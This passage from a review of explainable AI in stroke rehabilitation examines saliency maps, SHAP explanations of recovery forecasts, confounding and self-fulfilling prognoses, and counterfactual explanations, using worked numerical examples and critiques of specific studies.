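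The network classified 98% of the test recordings correctly. The researchers split the data by recording and do not mention keeping each patient's recordings in a single set, so the network had probably been trained on other recordings of most of the test patients. They took the gradient of the network's error with respect to each input, summed the values for each frame, and counted frames with totals above a threshold as compensation. In one recording, the resulting map highlighted ten frames and several points on the head, neck, shoulders and right arm. The video showed the patient moving his head and left shoulder sideways and lifting his right shoulder to raise his wrist.

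Therapists could save time if software took them straight to such frames. In recordings that contained compensation, the method found 96% of the compensatory frames and scored 0.91 on F2, a measure that penalises missed frames more than false alarms. Across all recordings, it found 44% of the compensatory frames and its F2-score was 0.44. Limiting the test to recordings with compensation is defensible if the network selects them first. But the patient was compensating in 66% of the frames in those recordings, so software that marked every frame would also have an F2-score of 0.91.

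*Frame-Level Real-Time Assessment of Stroke Rehabilitation Exercises from Video-Level Labeled Data* (Mesquita, Cóias and colleagues, 2025) reports a stricter test with 18 stroke patients. The patients performed five exercises, such as pretending to brush their hair or put on socks, and therapists found compensation in 538 of the 1,260 videos. The researchers turned gradient maps into frame-by-frame labels and used these to train a second, smaller network. They always tested this second network on a patient whose videos neither network had been trained on.

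When the labels came from plain gradients on an Action Transformer, one of the main networks, the second network ranked a compensatory frame above a normal one 53% to 55% of the time, close to guessing. With integrated gradients, it did so 72% of the time. The two methods gave almost the same result for a long short-term memory network, an older type, so the advantage of integrated gradients depends on the network.

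A network trained on the therapists' own frame labels reached 69%. Mesquita and colleagues suggest that labels from the maps can be more reliable than manual ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also used the therapists' labels to judge both networks, which makes it hard to show that those labels are unreliable. The more modest finding is still useful because it means a team can train a frame-by-frame detector without paying therapists to label every frame, although it needs some labelled frames to test the detector.

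Their published map is harder to interpret. It shows a patient pretending to brush his hair with his left arm, and it highlights the left elbow, wrist and fingers. The researchers take this as a sign of compensation because these joints stood out less in a normal movement. But brushing hair requires moving those joints, and the common compensations the researchers list are leaning the trunk, lifting the shoulder and bending the head. Integrated gradients may favour the hand here because the method multiplies each slope by the distance from the baseline. If the baseline is the starting pose, the hand travels furthest and gets the largest multiplier.

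### Joint sizes instead of a score sheet

Some developers sum the map over time and draw the result on the body. *A Point Cloud Transformer for Remote Monitoring and Automated Assessment* (Rafat, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) shows joints with higher integrated gradients values as larger and darker. Its model treats the skeleton as a cloud of points, links the points into curves, and uses attention to compare joints and moments.

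The researchers trained the model separately on three public datasets. The largest contains 78 people doing five back exercises, of whom 34 were patients with chronic motor disorders. The model's average error was 0.13 to 0.56 points, on a scale where the researchers count a score of 40 or more as accurate. It beat the best earlier network on four of the five exercises. However, the researchers chose the best version of the model by checking it on the test set after every pass through the training data, which makes its errors look smaller than they would be with new patients. The second dataset has 29 people, including 15 patients, and the model sorted their exercises into correct and incorrect with an average accuracy of 98%. The third has ten people, all of them healthy.

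When people raised their arms well or moderately well, the largest joints in the drawing were the left shoulder, elbow and wrist and the right elbow. In poor attempts, the spine and wrists were larger. Rafat and colleagues interpret this as compensation or poor alignment and propose that patients use the drawing to decide which joints to correct.

This use conflicts with their own description of the method. They explain that joint size shows only how strongly a joint influenced the score, not whether it raised or lowered it, a limit shared by PhaseAware's review cues. A patient who practises alone at home might therefore try to change the part of the exercise he does best. A signed map with two colours would be safer. Developers who prefer to show size alone should at least use absolute values, because discarding negative values would hide the joints that lowered the score.

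The spine also received little attribution in some exercises where it matters to the movement. Rafat and colleagues suggest that gradients may have levelled off, that features may interact, or that the spine is less informative in some phases. The last reason concerns the model itself, which may make little use of the spine. If so, the drawing shows the model correctly, and a therapist should know about this gap in the model. Drawing a larger spine would make the explanation look more plausible but reflect the model less faithfully.

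### A map over electrodes and time

A muscle signal swings above and below zero many times in a tenth of a second, so a clinician can't interpret the importance of a single sample. Adding up the importance values within short windows produces a more readable map. With 50-millisecond windows, one gesture in the study by Anastasiev and colleagues becomes a grid of four electrodes by 15 windows. For a fist, such a grid might be brightest for the electrode over the finger flexors between 200 and 350 milliseconds. A therapist could then check whether that electrode was picking up the right muscle. *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* mentions another approach, which takes the stretches of motion-sensor gesture recordings that strongly activate the model and groups them into recurring patterns.

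In *Spatiotemporal Dual-Channel Interpretable Hybrid Neural Network for HD-sEMG-Based Gesture Recognition*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) used far more electrodes, 128 in a dense grid. One branch of their network receives 21 named features for each electrode, such as the signal's variance and how often it crosses zero, and the other receives the raw signal. The network recognised eight hand gestures with 99.8% accuracy when the researchers trained and tested it on the same people. It reached 97.3% for a new person, but only after further training on half of that person's recordings.

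The researchers used SHAP to rank the 21 features, then kept 12 based on this ranking and on how much the features overlapped. In a test of the feature branch, this removed 43% of its weights and constants and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The reduction is useful in a battery-powered device whether or not the ranking reflects anything about muscles.

The raw-signal branch produces a second kind of picture, which shows connections between electrodes and which Cai and colleagues present as a view of how muscles interact. The connections are attention weights, and the network compares each electrode only with the two whose signals most closely resemble its own. Neighbouring electrodes often pick up the same muscle, so a strong connection may show one muscle measured twice.

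All 18 people in this study were healthy volunteers aged 23 to 26. Research on patients' hand gestures has used other approaches. Anastasiev and colleagues tested 25 stroke patients. *Evaluating Stroke-Related Motor Impairment and Recovery Using Macroscopic and Microscopic Features* tested 11 patients and eight healthy people, and used ten named features, which a clinician can inspect without a saliency map. Wrist extension was the best gesture for estimating a patient's stage of recovery, with 92% accuracy. An explanation that looks sensible for a healthy 25-year-old may not transfer to stroke patients, whose opposing muscles often contract together.

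Two studies have applied explanation methods to patients' muscle signals in other tasks. *Interpreting Stroke-Impaired Electromyography Patterns through Explainable Artificial Intelligence* used leg muscle signals recorded during walking to distinguish 48 stroke patients from 75 healthy people. SHAP ranked features from the calf and the back of the thigh highest. The ranking labels the muscles as right or left, but a stroke can weaken either side. Labeling them as affected or unaffected, as Slijepcevic and colleagues did with their force curves, would make the ranking easier for a therapist to interpret.

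In *Explainable AI for Intraoperative Motor-Evoked Potential Muscle Classification in Neurosurgery*, networks identified which muscle had responded when surgeons stimulated the brain's movement pathways. The researchers averaged Grad-CAM maps over all the signals in the training data. This works reasonably well because every response follows a stimulus at a known time. But a patient trying to make a fist starts when he is ready, so averaging the maps from ten attempts could spread a peak that is clear in each one across half a second.

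### When and where, but not what was wrong

Suppose a map of the man's reach is bright at the elbow between 40% and 60% of the movement. The elbow may be too bent at that point, straightening too slowly, or straightening normally after a late start. The same bright patch could indicate any of these problems, which call for different exercises. *Adaptive Group-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Time-Series Rehabilitation Data* (2026) criticizes SHAP values for motion sensors on similar grounds, because the values identify a feature or channel but offer little guidance on what to change.

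The simplest remedy is to show the movement as well. If the screen plots the man's elbow angle against the range from his unaffected arm, and marks the bright period beneath the curve, the therapist can see whether the curve is too low, too flat or shifted to the right.

Late movements are especially hard to explain because a network can detect them at two different times. It may respond when the elbow should have moved but didn't, in which case the therapist would see a motionless arm highlighted. It may also respond later, when the elbow finally moves, and the highlight would then fall on a movement that looks fine.

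Cabai, Matera and Gustafson (2026), in *From Motion Data to Meaning*, replace gradients with a heatmap of how far a patient's movement is from a typical one, joint by joint and frame by frame. This is closer to how a therapist compares movements, but it can misrepresent their model. The model groups patients using dynamic time warping, which stretches and squeezes recordings until similar movements line up, while the heatmap compares frames without this alignment. A normal squat performed slightly late could therefore produce large red areas, even if the delay made almost no difference to the patient's classification. The researchers have not yet tested their system with clinicians or patients. Wang, Khan and colleagues also combine time warping with attribution methods in MicroXercise, a home-exercise system that gives feedback as video, text and scores.

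Preparing the data can also remove information a therapist wants. Slijepcevic and colleagues resampled every step to 101 points, which made slow and fast steps the same length, so no part of the map can directly represent how long a step took. Lee and Choy kept the original speed and filled the end of shorter recordings with the starting position to bring them up to 394 frames. A network could then recognise slow patients by the lack of filling. The filled part had little importance in the map they show, but a developer should check this for every new model.

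Sensor signals can change for reasons that have nothing to do with the patient. Neighbouring electrodes in the grid that Cai and colleagues used are only 7.5 to 10 millimetres apart, so a sleeve of electrodes that slips by a centimetre can move the bright spot to the next electrode even when the patient uses the same muscle. Motion sensors can drift, so a joint angle may appear to grow during a session while the joint moves as before. Because integrated gradients multiplies by the distance from the baseline, this drift can make the last repetitions look more important than the first. Xiang and colleagues note that movement artefacts also made relevance scores less consistent in a study of wearable sensors.

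Researchers have no correct answer to check against when they evaluate a map of the frames that influenced a network's output, so they compare the map with therapists' labels for each frame, statistical differences between groups, or an expert's opinion. These all describe the patient's movement, while the map is supposed to describe the network's calculation. Suppose a patient leans in frames 100 to 150, and the network gives him a low score because it detects the lean from his head dropping in frame 90. A faithful map will highlight frame 90 and match the therapist's labels poorly. The mismatch would still be worth investigating, because the network could give the same low score to a patient who drops his head to look at a cup without leaning.

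## Explaining predictions of recovery and therapy outcome

A therapist who doubts a saliency map can check it against the recording, but can't check a forecast of recovery until the outcome is known. By then the patient has had months of therapy, which may have changed whether he regained the use of his hand. Forecasting models also have fewer examples to learn from, because one patient can supply hundreds of reaches to train a movement classifier but only one outcome at six months.

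### Three forecasts after stroke

Van der Gun, Meskers and colleagues (2025), in *Can machine learning improve on the early prediction of upper limb recovery*, used a machine learning model and data from four Dutch studies to forecast patients' scores on the Action Research Arm Test six months after a stroke. The test scores how well a person can grasp, lift and move objects, from 0 to 57. The model's inputs were earlier scores on the same test, the ability to raise the arm sideways and straighten the fingers, and the time since the stroke. For predictions made in the first week after the stroke, its median error was about 4 points, compared with 14 for an older statistical model. But for a quarter of the patients, it was off by more than 12 points.

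Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Transition to Functional Upper Limb Recovery*, studied patients who could not use their affected arm when they arrived at a hospital in Seoul. A random forest predicted whether they would reach each of three thresholds by discharge: 32 points on the Fugl-Meyer Assessment, moving two blocks a minute, and a pinch force of 1.1 kilograms. Its inputs included clinical scores, brain scans and the muscles' response to magnetic stimulation of the brain.

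In *Development and internal validation of an artificial intelligence-driven precision rehabilitation model*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) predicted which patients would have a poor outcome. They defined an outcome as poor if the patient scored below 85 on the Modified Barthel Index, a measure of independence in daily activities, or improved by less than two points on a scale of neurological damage. They also defined an outcome as good if the patient did well on either measure, so a patient who did well on only one fits both definitions.

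| Study | Patients | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Gun and colleagues | 296 with usable data | 59 patients held back at random, 49 of them for the first-week forecast | Median error of about 4 points |
| Park and colleagues | 624 to 739 for each threshold | 40 to 61 patients admitted in later years | AUC of 0.82, 0.96 and 0.88 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 268 | 80 patients held back at random | AUC of 0.86 |

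The figures for Park and colleagues come from the version of their model that uses only data available at admission. The figures in their abstract (0.80, 0.96 and 0.89) come from a version that also uses the amount of therapy each patient had received by discharge, so therapists could not use it on a patient's first day.

The test groups are so small that one patient can change these figures considerably. In the Fugl-Meyer test group, five of the 40 patients reached the threshold, and the admission model identified two of them. The AUC compares each of those five with each of the other 35, 175 pairs in all. If one of the five moved from the top of the ranking to the bottom, 35 pairs would change and the AUC would fall by 0.20.

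None of the three studies tested its model on patients from a separate source, and Aravindkumar and colleagues found no such test in any of the 36 healthcare studies they reviewed.

### Why the starting score comes first

Most explanations of these models show that patients who start with more movement or independence end with more. SHAP ranked the starting arm score highest in the Dutch model and the starting Barthel score highest in the model of Zhang and colleagues. In the Seoul model, the starting Fugl-Meyer score and the condition of the corticospinal tract had the most influence.

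*eXplainable AI Allows Predicting Upper Limb Rehabilitation Outcomes in Sub-Acute Stroke Patients* (Gandolfi, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues, 2023) compared four methods of explaining one random forest. According to the review by Aravindkumar and colleagues, these were SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and the forest's own importance measure, which typically scores a feature by how much splitting the data on it reduced the error during training. The four methods agreed on the most relevant features, and initial motor impairment, measured with simple clinical scales, had the largest effect.

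Gandolfi and colleagues take this agreement as a sign of stability. The agreement does make it more likely that the forest relies on the starting score. But all four methods explain the same forest, so they could agree just as well if the forest had learned a misleading shortcut or if the ranking would change with retraining.

The starting score's dominance is partly arithmetic, because

final score = starting score + gain

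If starting scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, gains have a standard deviation of 10, and the two are unrelated, the variance of the final scores is 20² + 10² = 500. The starting score accounts for 400 of that, or 80%. In practice, gains depend on the starting score, partly because patients near the top of a scale have little room to improve, but the final score still includes the starting score.

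Thresholds have a similar effect. The patients in Seoul who reached 32 points on the Fugl-Meyer had started at 17 on average and needed another 15, while those who did not had started at 7 and needed 25.

A therapist gains little from this explanation because she measured the starting score herself and already knows that severely affected patients tend to recover less. It would help her more to know why two patients who both start at 5 points end up with very different scores. Slides from NIH StrokeNet (2017) show that, without a model, physical therapists' six-month predictions were right 86% of the time for arm scores below 10, but only 47% of the time for scores between 10 and 56.

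The Dutch model also made its largest errors among patients with low starting scores. Some recovered without the early shoulder or finger movement that usually signals a good outcome, and others had that movement but did not recover. Two patients with identical inputs get identical forecasts and SHAP charts, even if only one regains the use of his hand. Clinicians therefore can't tell from the chart that the forecast is wrong for one of them.

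An engineer can make the chart more informative by using patients with a similar starting score as SHAP's reference group. The shares then show how this patient differs from those patients. One difference might be whether the corticospinal tract can be traced on a scan. Park and colleagues could trace it in 88% of the patients who reached the Fugl-Meyer threshold and 48% of those who did not. This would give a therapist information she can't get by watching the patient move, though the tract isn't something she can train.

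### A prognosis without a follow-up

A study with "prognosis" in its title may not have followed patients to observe their outcomes. In *Rehab-DRLX*, Alsolai, Khan and colleagues (2026) present a model that combines reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, with a transformer. They say it predicts the probability that a patient will regain functional independence.

The data came from 25 volunteers aged 20 to 60, whose diagnoses the article does not give. They performed ten exercises in front of a depth camera, and physiotherapists rated each recording from 0 to 1 for coordination, smoothness, balance and completion. The model learned to reproduce those ratings, so Rehab-DRLX scores movement, like the models in earlier sections. Nobody measured the volunteers again weeks or months later, so the results contain no evidence about recovery. The article also describes brain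 scans and clinical records as inputs, but its account of data collection covers only camera recordings.

One strength of the validation is that Alsolai and colleagues divided the volunteers into five groups and always tested the model on people it had not trained on, though each test group had only five people. They report the accuracy as 94.6% in one place and 95.3% in another, and do not state which rating separates a correct class from an incorrect one.

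To evaluate the attention heatmaps, three physiotherapists marked the important phases of each exercise. The model's attention matched their marks with a score of 0.78. This score measures plausibility, but it needs a comparison with chance. If the marked phases filled 78% of a recording, attention scattered at random would score about the same. Alsolai and colleagues also added a training term meant to concentrate attention on a few moments, so a sharply focused heatmap may partly reflect that choice.

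The SHAP plot ranks hip stability, knee movement, smoothness, balance and joint coordination highest. These closely resemble the qualities the physiotherapists were rating, so the plot is at most evidence that the model learned the rating scheme. A hospital that used the model to forecast independence would be treating a single performance as a prediction of the patient's future.

### When therapy appears to do harm

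Models trained on real outcomes can mislead more dangerously, especially when treatment is one of their inputs. Suppose a hospital has records of 200 stroke patients, half with mild and half with severe impairment. Therapists gave each patient either 20 or 60 hours of arm therapy, with more hours for those who needed more help.

| Impairment | Recovered after 20 hours | Recovered after 60 hours |
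|---|---|---|
| Mild | 56 of 80 (70%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Severe | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All patients | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

A model that receives only the hours of therapy will predict a 60% chance of recovery after 20 hours and 40% after 60. The average is 50%, so SHAP attributes −10 percentage points to 60 hours of therapy. This describes the model accurately, but a manager would be wrong to read it as evidence that therapy harms patients. Recovery was 10 points more common with 60 hours in both severity groups. It was less common with 60 hours overall only because most of the patients who had 60 hours were severely impaired, a problem statisticians call confounding by severity.

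The mistake could prevent some patients from recovering. If the hospital cut therapy for the 80 severely impaired patients from 60 hours to 20, and the hours caused the difference in recovery within each group, about 16 of them would recover instead of 24.

Giving the model each patient's severity corrects its predictions but not necessarily the explanation. Take a severely impaired patient who had 60 hours, for whom the improved model correctly predicts 30%. Interventional SHAP gives the hours a share of +5 points: they add 10 points, but half the reference group had them too. Conditional SHAP averages two steps:

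- Hours first: the prediction falls from 50% to 40%, a change of −10.
- Hours after severity: the prediction rises from 28%, the average for severe patients, to 30%, a change of +2.

The average is −4. The chart therefore shows therapy as a negative factor even though the model predicts better recovery with more of it.

In Park and colleagues' SHAP plots, more sessions of electrical muscle stimulation and magnetic brain stimulation went with a lower predicted chance of recovery. They attribute this to how doctors choose patients for these treatments, which is a more likely explanation than harm from the treatments. The average number of electrical stimulation sessions also hardly differed between patients who reached the Fugl-Meyer threshold (26) and those who did not (27).

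The same bias can make a treatment look better than it is, so favorable results need as much caution as unfavorable ones. In Seoul, patients who started rehabilitation early and had more robot-assisted sessions were more likely to recover, but doctors tend to refer patients with better prospects sooner. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 84% of patients with a good outcome had received structured rehabilitation, compared with 69% of those with a poor one. Both groups of researchers warn against reading these results as treatment effects, yet Park and colleagues conclude that therapy "modulated" the chance of recovery, which is a causal claim.

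The number of sessions may also be a result of recovery. A therapist might stop robot training when a patient makes no progress, in which case few sessions would predict a poor outcome without causing it.

### Prognostic factors and treatment effects

A prognostic factor is anything that helps to predict an outcome. A treatment effect is the difference a treatment makes to the same patients. For the invented hospital, the two can be written as

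prognostic difference = P(recovery among those who had 60 hours) − P(recovery among those who had 20)

treatment effect = P(recovery if everyone had 60 hours) − P(recovery if everyone had 20)

The prognostic difference is 40% − 60% = −20 points. If severity was the only reason some patients were given more therapy hours, the treatment effect is 55% − 45% = +10 points. SHAP and LIME cannot convert a prognostic difference into a treatment effect.

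A randomised trial can estimate the effect because chance decides who gets 60 hours, which spreads mild and severe patients evenly between the groups. Van der Gun and colleagues used data from one such trial, EXPLICIT. Patients with a poor outlook received electrical stimulation triggered by their own muscle signals, and those with a good outlook received training that made them use the affected arm. The trial found no effect on arm scores at six months. To learn which patients benefit most, researchers have to compare a treatment's effect between groups of patients, which takes many more participants.

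When a trial is impossible, researchers can compare similar patients who received different amounts of therapy. This works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the therapist's decision and the patient's recovery. For example, a therapist may give extra hours to a patient who seems determined, but few databases record determination.

Surprising explanations can still suggest what to study. In *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery* (2026), which followed patients after fracture surgery, heart disease and bone density affected the models' predictions in unexpected directions. The researchers treat these results as preliminary signals.

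### Forecasts that make themselves come true

An accurate forecast can also do harm once people act on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cancer centre that reserves radiotherapy for the patients a model predicts will live longest. The model predicts short survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they lose the treatment, even though these tumours respond best to it. They then die sooner than they would have with radiotherapy, which makes the prediction appear accurate.

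The invented hospital could make the same mistake. Suppose it starts by giving everyone 60 hours of therapy, and 80 of 100 mildly impaired patients and 30 of 100 severely impaired patients recover. It then buys a model that predicts these rates correctly and reserves the 60 hours for patients who are likely to recover. The severely impaired patients now get 20 hours, and only 20 of them recover, ten fewer than before. Yet the model's AUC rises from 0.75 to 0.80 because the two groups' recovery rates are further apart.

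Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen even with a very simple model. Their proof assumes that a single yes-or-no feature divides the patients and that previously either all of them or none received the treatment. Rehabilitation doesn't fit these assumptions exactly, since patients receive different amounts of therapy, but a high AUC after a hospital starts using a model still doesn't show that patients are better off.

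Calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, is more informative. The hospital's model predicted that 30% of severely impaired patients would recover, and now only 20% do. Under the proof's assumptions, a model that stays well calibrated after its introduction has changed nothing that matters to patients. But better care can also make a model poorly calibrated. If the hospital had used the forecast to give severely impaired patients extra help and 40% had recovered, the model would also have been wrong by 10 points. Staff need to check whether patients are doing better or worse than predicted, and whether their therapy has changed. Retraining the model too soon would hide the problem, because its new forecast of 20% would match the results of the reduced therapy.

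A persuasive explanation can make it easier to give up on a patient. A forecast of poor recovery depends partly on how much therapy similar patients received in the past, even if the explanation lists only severe weakness and a damaged corticospinal tract. If clinicians had long given patients with these impairments little therapy, the model would have learned the results of that decision, and the explanation would attribute them to the impairments. A therapist who finds the explanation convincing may give the patient's therapy hours to someone else, and the patient may stop practising.

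Some stroke professionals worry that a poor forecast could lower a patient's mood and motivation for therapy, as *Using the Behaviour Change Wheel to develop an intervention to improve conversations* (2025) reports. *When medical training amplifies therapeutic nihilism* (2026), a survey in Central Africa, found that health professionals were pessimistic about stroke recovery and recommended few hours of therapy, but a survey cannot show that one caused the other.

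The best evidence from practice is more reassuring. *Predicting Recovery Potential for Individual Stroke Patients Increases Rehabilitation Efficiency* (Stinear, Byblow and colleagues, 2017) evaluated PREP, a method that forecasts arm recovery from clinical measures and biomarkers. Therapists received forecasts for 110 patients but not for 82 others. Scoop (2017) reported that patients whose therapists had forecasts went home a week earlier on average. Stinear said in Medical Xpress' *New tests help better stroke outcomes* (2017) that the forecasts changed the goals and content of therapy but not the amount, and that patients recovered just as well.

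So a forecast need not lead to less therapy. An average over all patients could still hide harm to the few with the worst forecasts, and the result may not apply to a hospital that uses forecasts to ration places. As a sensible safeguard, the University of Auckland's guidance for PREP users states that everyone needs therapy and that a patient whose arm is still improving after three months may need more.

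### What to show next to the explanation

A forecast should include a range of likely scores. Van der Gun and colleagues give an 80% prediction interval, which should contain the patient's actual score four times out of five. Two weeks after the stroke, the interval contained the actual score for 79% of test patients, compared with 66% for the older model. SHAP divides only the single most likely score among the model's inputs, so a SHAP chart can make an uncertain forecast look precise.

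Clinicians also need to be able to read the interval around a forecast. Van der Gun and colleagues showed 20 clinicians, most of them occupational therapists, three designs for displaying it. The most popular design plotted the patient's past scores with the forecast and its interval, and used a shaded curve to show how likely each score was. Some clinicians did not understand the curve. Thirteen thought the design was suitable for discussions with patients, and 18 wanted labels for the most likely score and the ends of the interval.

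A therapist who is given a forecast as a percentage needs to know how well it is calibrated. Park and colleagues report calibration slopes of 2.0 for the Fugl-Meyer threshold and 4.6 for the block test, where 1 is ideal. A slope above 1 means the forecasts are not spread out enough. With a slope of 2 and no other error, a forecast of 30% means an actual chance of about 16%, and a forecast of 70% means about 84%. The SHAP shares would still add up exactly to the wrong percentage. Park and colleagues advise against using their percentages for individual patients until someone has recalibrated the model on new data.

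The screen should also show how much therapy the forecast assumes. *Patient's assessment and prediction of recovery after stroke* (2023) distinguishes spontaneous recovery from the recovery expected with rehabilitation, and a patient who hears only "a 30% chance" can't tell which one is meant.

Data on comparable patients make predictions easier to discuss. For the man with the cup, the screen might also show that 12 of 40 patients with similar starting scores regained useful movement in the hand, and that most of them had 45 minutes of arm therapy a day. With only 40 patients, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%. The therapist can also look up what happened to the 12 and check whether he resembles them. If he asks how much 90 minutes a day would improve his chances, she will need evidence from a trial.

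## Counterfactual explanations and explanations written by language models

Patients who get a poor score often ask what they should have done differently. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the model's inputs that would have produced a different output, such as "if the trunk had leaned a little over five degrees less, the model would not have classified this movement as compensation". This kind of explanation needs no chart and sounds like advice. The same is true of text written by language models, which several research groups now use to turn movement data into reports and feedback. In both cases, therapists need to know where the explanation came from before acting on it.

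### The nearest input with a different output

Take a model that estimates from two angles, in degrees, whether a seated patient compensates as she reaches for a cup:

log-odds of compensating = 0.08 × trunk lean + 0.05 × shoulder elevation − 2.0

The probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)), and the model labels the reach as compensation if this is above 0.50. An invented patient leans 20° and lifts her shoulder 16°. Her log-odds are 1.6 + 0.8 − 2.0 = 0.4, a probability of about 0.60. Either of two changes brings her to the threshold:

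| Change | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Trunk lean from 20° to 15° | 1.2 + 0.8 − 2.0 = 0 | 0.50 |
| Shoulder elevation from 16° to 8° | 1.6 + 0.4 − 2.0 = 0 | 0.50 |

Any further reduction, however small, changes the label.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, look for the input closest to the real one that gives the desired output. They minimise

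λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the patient's real input, x′ the altered one, f the model, y′ the desired output and d the distance between the two inputs. Unlike training, which adjusts a model's weights to fit the data, this search adjusts the patient's data and keeps the weights fixed. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

The choice of distance can decide which change the therapist sees. In degrees, the lean needs the smaller change. But shoulder elevation may vary more between patients, which would make 8° a fairly ordinary difference. Wachter and colleagues therefore divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how far patients typically are from the median:

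d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

With a MAD of 4° for lean and 8° for elevation, the distances are 5/4 = 1.25 and 8/8 = 1, so the nearest counterfactual is now the one that changes shoulder elevation, even though the patient and the model are the same. *FOCUS* (2019), which presents a search method for models made of decision trees, cautions that "optimal" refers to the algorithm's solution, which may not be the best change in the real world.

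*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) measures distance by the number of features that change. The two options are equally near by that measure, and the paper's method would combine them into the single statement "lean below 15° or shoulder elevation below 8°".

### Few changes, realistic values and several alternatives

A therapist can coach one change more easily than six, so it helps that adding up absolute differences, as the MAD formula does, tends to leave most features unchanged. Squaring the differences spreads the change across more features. With squared differences in degrees, this patient's nearest counterfactual would be about 3.6° less lean and 2.2° less shoulder elevation.

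The search also needs limits, because it can return impossible values. When Wachter and colleagues used squared, unscaled differences on a model of law students' grades, one counterfactual gave a student a grade-point average of −1.6. For a diabetes model, they kept every value within the range in the training data. Such limits help less with movement, since two joint angles can each be normal but impossible together.

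Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, a free software library that suggests several alternatives at once. It minimises

average output penalty + λ₁ × average distance from the person − λ₂ × diversity

The output penalty falls to zero once a suggestion is safely past the threshold. For two suggestions, diversity is 1 − 1/(1 + distance between them)², which is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 if the distance is 1. After the search, the software restores slightly changed features to their original values for as long as the new label holds. Users can also lock a feature or limit its range, so a clinic could prevent the software from suggesting a younger age.

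In tests on income, loan, credit and bail data, nearly all of DiCE's suggestions changed the output, even when the researchers asked for ten. Methods without the diversity term returned more duplicates and failures, but their suggestions were closer to the person's real data. *DiCE-Extended* (2025) reports that trained models performed notably worse on examples from the original DiCE, and suggests that these examples may not always match the models' decision boundaries. A developer can catch suggestions that fail by running each one through the model before showing it.

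*Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) points out that similar patients may get very different counterfactual suggestions. One patient's suggestions may also differ greatly from week to week, because a tiny difference in her movement can decide which of two almost equally close options comes first.

### Changing a whole recording

Raw recordings contain thousands of values that a counterfactual could change, and a search that treats each sensor channel separately may alter scattered moments and produce a movement no body could make. *Adaptive Group-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Time-Series Rehabilitation Data* tries to avoid this, using recordings of 31 patients with knee problems. The patients did squats, seated knee extensions and walking, performing each exercise correctly and with two typical errors. Eight motion sensors on their legs recorded 48 channels.

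The software finds the most similar recording that the network classifies as correct and blends parts of it into the patient's:

new recording = (1 − M) × patient's recording + M × correct recording

M contains a number from 0 to 1 for each channel at each moment. The search keeps M small and smooth, and it can switch off whole groups of channels. The resulting changes involved fewer groups than those from a channel-by-channel method, and they changed the label at least as reliably.

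"Change how the right thigh moves on the way down" is more useful to a therapist than 48 altered curves. But the correct recording may come from another patient, with longer legs or a less painful knee. The method also groups each sensor's acceleration and rotation separately, so it can change one without the other, which is impossible for a real thigh. The researchers give "reduce right hamstring activity during squat descent" as an example of the guidance they want, but their classifier used only motion sensors, which measure leg movement, not muscle activity.

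### A better score and a missed cup

The patient with the 20° lean uses her trunk to bring her hand to the cup because her elbow will not extend far enough. If her shoulder is 50 centimetres above her hips, a 20° lean moves it forward by 50 × sin 20° = 17.1 centimetres, and a 15° lean by 12.9. If she follows the counterfactual and leans only 15°, but her elbow extends no further than before, her hand will stop about four centimetres short of the cup.

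The model will still lower her probability to 0.50, because neither angle shows whether she reached the cup. If she tries to make up the distance by lifting her shoulder another 8°, her log-odds will be 1.2 + 1.2 − 2.0 = 0.4, and her probability will return to 0.60.

The counterfactual is entirely faithful to the model, but it assumes that everything else stays the same, which is often impossible in a body. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) points out that such counterfactuals rely on the trained model. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's counterfactuals start instead from a causal model, which for this patient would have to describe how her elbow, trunk and hand affect one another. Wachter and colleagues consider causal models very hard to build, but accept that medical professionals may need them to choose an intervention.

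Mothilal and colleagues found a similar problem in their own results. One of DiCE's suggestions for a higher income included getting married, probably because married people in the data earned more. They propose filtering out suggestions that break known causal rules. For reaching, a rule could allow trunk lean to fall only if elbow extension rises. This would remove the advice to lean less while keeping the elbow just as bent, if elbow extension is one of the model's inputs.

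Even a physically possible counterfactual may be a poor guide to treatment. If the patient's elbow is unlikely to improve, leaning may be her best way of drinking without help, and training her to stop would make her less independent.

Counterfactuals are better suited to checking the data, a use that Wachter and colleagues recommend. A difference of just over 5° in trunk lean would change this patient's label. If the camera's estimate is often wrong by that much, the therapist should treat the result as borderline and watch the video.

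### Ranges instead of single values

A patient cannot hold her trunk at exactly 14.9°, so an interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature, chosen so that every combination within the ranges changes the output. For this patient, the ranges could be 10° to 14° for trunk lean and 12° to 16° for shoulder elevation. The least favourable combination has log-odds of 1.12 + 0.8 − 2.0 = −0.08, a probability of 0.48, so every combination in these ranges gets the new label.

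Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested such ranges on 236 online participants with a model that predicted Dutch house prices. Each participant received no explanation, SHAP values, single-point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The experiment had three parts:

- **Estimating the price with the model's help.** Participants saw the house, the prediction and any explanation. Those with interval counterfactuals came closer to the true price than those without an explanation. SHAP and point counterfactuals had no statistically significant effect.
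- **Predicting the model.** Participants saw only the house and guessed both its price and the model's prediction. The groups did not differ significantly.
- **Choosing who estimates.** Participants decided whether to use the model's estimate or their own. The interval group chose the model more often than the group without explanations, but not when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

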